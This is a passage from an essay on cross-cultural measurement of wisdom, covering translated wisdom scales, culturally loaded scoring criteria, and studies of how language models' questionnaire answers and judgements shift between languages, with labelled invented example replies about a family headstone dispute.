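A wisdom test would work better across languages and cultures if people everywhere had much the same idea of wisdom. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) studied whether they do in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*. Their roughly 2,700 participants included students in Canada and Peru, Zulu speakers in South Africa and Meitei speakers in India. Participants imagined different people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. They compared one of these people, such as a scientist, with others, such as a teacher or a 12-year-old, on 19 characteristics. Then they rated how wise each person was.

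Two dimensions summarised the comparisons in every region. Reflective orientation includes thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. Socio-emotional awareness includes caring about others' feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. The people rated wisest were high on both, but reflective orientation correlated more strongly with ratings of wisdom (.47) than socio-emotional awareness did (.23). Among people who didn't seem very reflective, the more caring ones were rated slightly less wise.

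The regions did not agree completely. The data met the standard for metric measurement invariance (similar loadings in every group) only when Rudnev and colleagues let three characteristics vary. One was considering someone else's perspective, which was associated with caring about feelings in China and with thinking logically in India. The researchers found no meaningful pattern in these differences, but they matter for testing because measures of wise reasoning routinely give credit for perspective-taking.

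The broad agreement is encouraging, but it has two limits. The researchers chose the 19 characteristics, so a quality that only some communities associate with wisdom, such as praying, could not form its own dimension. And people who share an idea of what a wise person is like might still rate the same piece of advice differently.

### Translated scales

For a Spanish version of Ardelt's scale, García-Campayo and colleagues had two researchers translate the items separately. Two bilingual linguists who didn't know the scale then translated them back into English, and a native English speaker compared the English versions. The team also excluded 176 people who weren't from Spain, so that participants would speak a similar variety of Spanish. Only 20 of the 39 items grouped under their intended dimension. It's unclear whether the translation caused this, because no English-speaking group answered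 the scale for comparison.

Webster's scale has had similar problems. According to Fung and colleagues, a Portuguese version produced different factors, including one they call "mood". The Portuguese word *humor* can mean either mood or humour, so part of that difference may come from translating the results into English. In Argentina, researchers combined Webster's items with those of another scale and cut the total to 20, but the shortened scale fit only marginally.

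The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale did better, as Cheng and colleagues found that its items grouped the same way, with similar loadings, in China and the United States. Chinese participants averaged higher in both cross-national studies (4.02 against 3.67 in the second). But Chinese and American participants with the same overall level of wise reasoning rated some strategies differently, including looking at the conflict as an outsider. The higher average is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese participants reasoned more wisely.

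### Criteria that carry cultural assumptions

A perfect translation would still leave the scoring rules, which may suit some communities better than others.

| What earns credit | What the rule assumes | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Considering other values | The people involved may disagree about values. | A family shares one tradition and only wants to know how to keep it. |
| Looking for a compromise | Both sides have a fair claim. | One side is wronging the other. |
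| Predicting a resolution | People settle conflicts openly. | Relatives keep the peace by never raising the subject. |
| Admitting uncertainty | Hedging is a sign of humility. | A family has asked its eldest member to decide. |

Imagine a man whose dying father asked for burial in his home village, which would cost the family three months' wages. Here is an invented answer:

> A son keeps that promise. His cousins can share the cost, and the village will feed the mourners if he sends word today. If the road floods, they should wait a week for it to clear.

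The answer shows practical knowledge and includes a backup plan, but it considers only one set of values. "A son keeps that promise" closely resembles the dogmatic statements that score 1 for value relativism under the Berlin manual. Listeners in a community that prizes fidelity to tradition might think it the wisest thing anyone had said.

The criterion is still useful here, because the man's wife may need the money for school fees, and she belongs to the same tradition. A rater who takes off marks because the answer ignores her is applying the criterion sensibly, but one who does so because the answer never mentions cremation may just be bringing in an outside alternative that nobody in the family wants.

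Rewarding unfair compromises, as in the case of the blackmailed widow, can also skew comparisons between cultures. *Aging and wisdom* accepts that wise reasoning can sometimes lead people to endorse conflict, as when a leader pushes through an unpopular reform that benefits society in the long run. A coder who rewards every compromise would miss this and tend to favour people from places where open confrontation is rare.

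### Why a model's score can change with the language

If a model scores differently in two languages, the translation may have changed the question, the language may have led the model to a different answer, or the raters may have applied a different standard.

A mistranslated answer option can affect every item in a questionnaire. When Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) machine-translated a Big Five questionnaire for *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Google Translate turned the option "a little agree" into a Korean phrase meaning "hardly agree". The researchers caught the mistake. If they had missed it, the Korean version would have had no option for slight agreement, and the resulting scores might have looked like a difference in personality.

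Huang and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the questionnaire in 2,500 combinations of language, wording and format, covering ten languages. A trait's average differed by more than 0.15 points in only 7 of 135 comparisons. But 77 of the 2,500 results were far from the rest, nearly all of them in Arabic or Chinese with numbered options where 1 meant strong agreement. The researchers suspect the model had trouble interpreting the options in those languages.

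Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) found larger shifts in *AIPsychoBench*, which used a wider range of questionnaires. They gave six models 777 questions in English and seven other languages. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English scores by 5 to 20.2% of the maximum, or 0.25 to about 1 point on a scale with a maximum of 5. The count of 43 is less striking because each subscale had seven chances to differ, one for each language.

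The largest shift was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. The Big Five has no such items, which may be one reason Huang and colleagues found so little change. Among wisdom items, the San Diego scale's "My spiritual belief gives me inner strength" is probably the most likely to shift with language.

Refusals also complicate these comparisons. With the original questionnaires and no added prompt, only 70% of the answers that Xie and colleagues collected were valid, ranging from 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87% for Gemini 2.0. A model may decline different items in different languages, so the researchers compared only items with valid answers in both. This makes the comparison fair but may exclude the sensitive items on which language matters most. Refusals may be less of a problem now. Each of the 25 models that Contreras tested refused fewer than 0.1% of the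 items, though those items were about chatbots' habits rather than human experiences.

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) tested whether the language itself changes a model's attitudes. They chose English and Chinese because both are common in training data, so any difference is less likely to come from poor comprehension. Earlier studies they cite found that models give more collectivist answers in Chinese and that their answers to geopolitical questions vary with the language.

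Xu and Hu gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B questionnaires on the stigma of mental illness and checked the Chinese versions by back-translation. On a scale measuring shame about seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, while Qwen3 averaged 2.41 and 2.20. Scores on nearly all the other scales differed in the same direction. Research on people has found more stigma in East Asia, so the models may have learned these attitudes from Chinese text.

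The models also judged whether conversations about a troubled person contained stigma. GPT-4o caught 47% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 43% in Chinese. A model coding responses for wisdom might likewise miss a dogmatic remark in one language that it would catch in another.

Human raters' standards may vary too. In the study of Japan and the United States, a coder from each culture scored 50 translated answers from the other culture, and the coders agreed 80% of the time. On a three-point scale, their scores could still differ by 0.2 points on average if all the disagreements were by one point in the same direction.

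How much a model's questionnaire scores shift between languages is a poor guide to how much its judgements will shift. GPT-4o's questionnaire scores generally moved more than Qwen3's, but its accuracy in judging the conversations fell by only about 2 percentage points in Chinese, compared with about 5 for Qwen3. Contreras's finding that self-descriptions barely match behaviour supports this. Researchers therefore need to test a model's advice directly to find out whether it changes with the language.

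Translating an item doesn't make it new to a model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) checked whether 37 models had memorised questionnaires with published Lithuanian translations. Word-for-word recall was rare. Twenty-two models showed none, and the highest rate was 4.7%. But a model given a Berlin dilemma in Lithuanian could draw on the English sample answers.

### The headstone letter in English and Japanese

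Grossmann's letter about the headstone that Dawn ordered without asking her brothers, Ralph and Curt, can show how to tell these causes apart.

The letter doesn't say whether Dawn is the older or younger sister, but a Japanese translator has to choose, because everyday Japanese has separate words for an older sister (*ane*) and a younger one (*imōto*). Suppose the translator picks *ane*, and a model then answers both versions. These replies are invented, and the second is translated into English.

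Reply to the English letter:

> Dawn shouldn't have ordered it alone, and her brothers don't owe her a third of a price they never agreed to. They could tell her that plainly and offer what a simple stone would have cost.

Reply to the Japanese letter:

> As the eldest, she has probably felt responsible for the grave all these years. Ralph should thank her first. Then an uncle could raise the question of money, so that nobody has to refuse her to her face.

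To check the translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the Japanese letter back into English. If the result says "older sister", the added fact is easy to spot. But the translator may write just "sister", and then the back-translation won't show the problem and a bilingual reader has to find it by comparing the Japanese letter with the original.

The researchers can then tell the model in English that Dawn is the eldest. If the English reply now mentions her sense of duty, the translator's choice explains that part of the difference. From then on, both letters should say whether she is older or younger.

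Studies cited in *Aging and wisdom* found that Japanese and Chinese adults prefer indirect ways of handling conflict, such as mediation by a third party, more than Americans do. The model may have suggested the uncle as a go-between because the letter was in Japanese, or because it assumed that the family lived in Japan. To find out which, researchers can state where the family lives and run both versions in both languages. This table gives invented figures for the share of replies that suggest a go-between.

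| Where the family lives | Letter in English | Letter in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 5% | 30% |
| Osaka | 35% | 60% |

Setting the case in Osaka instead of Ohio raises the rate at which the model suggests an uncle by 30 percentage points in either language, and writing the case in Japanese raises it by 25 points in either location. Living in Osaka may be a relevant reason to suggest an uncle. When the family lives in Ohio, the extra suggestions in Japanese come from the language alone. They might still be reasonable if the family speaks Japanese at home, but the language of the case doesn't establish that.

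The scores need a separate check. Suppose raters reading in English give the English replies 2.3 out of 3 and the translated Japanese replies 1.9, while raters reading in Japanese give both sets 2.2. Either the English translation lost something, such as a polite hedge, or the English raters expect people to be more direct. To find out which, bilingual raters could score the Japanese replies, half of them reading the originals and half the translations. If the originals get 2.2 and the translations 1.9, the translation probably caused the gap. If both get 2.2, the English raters' expectations are the more likely cause.

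Even a flawless translation would keep the American plot. In Japan, one child often takes over an existing family grave, so a Japanese writer might choose a different quarrel, such as one between two brothers who both refuse to look after a grave in a village they never visit. Researchers should have local writers write several such letters and translate them into English. If the model does better in English on the American letters and better in Japanese on the Japanese ones, each set favours its original language. If it does better in English on both, it may give worse advice in Japanese.

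### Should a model score the same everywhere?

The stigma results are a good argument for consistency across languages. Xu and Hu found that both models underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese than in English, though a user who feels hopeless needs help just as much in either language. A model that has learned local shame about mental illness fits the culture in a sense, but it serves the user worse. Xu and Hu want evaluators to check whether models apply comparable standards in every language.

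There is also a good argument for fitting advice to the setting. The Berlin criteria give credit for relating a problem to the person's culture, so a model that gave the same advice in Ohio and Osaka might deserve a lower mark. Refusing Dawn directly could ease tension in one family and end the relationship in another. A single standard for everyone may also, in practice, be that of the researchers in Berlin and Michigan who wrote the criteria.

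The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because advice can differ between two places and be equally good in both. The danger is that a model will treat the language of a question as proof of its cultural setting. In *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China*, Wei and Wang (2020) studied 487 people from 25 provinces and found that those from the rice-growing south reasoned more wisely than those from the wheat-growing north about conflicts with friends and at work. A model that gives one "Chinese" answer to everyone who writes in Chinese would ignore such differences. It would do better to use what the user says about the family, or to ask.

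For open dilemmas, researchers could let the advice vary and have people who know the setting score it. Clear-cut dilemmas should require the same action in every language, because a man with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance whatever language he speaks.

Local raters' judgments aren't always enough, though. In some places, a panel might approve of advice that hurries the 15-year-old girl into marriage. Her perspective is local too, so the panel should include women who married at her age.
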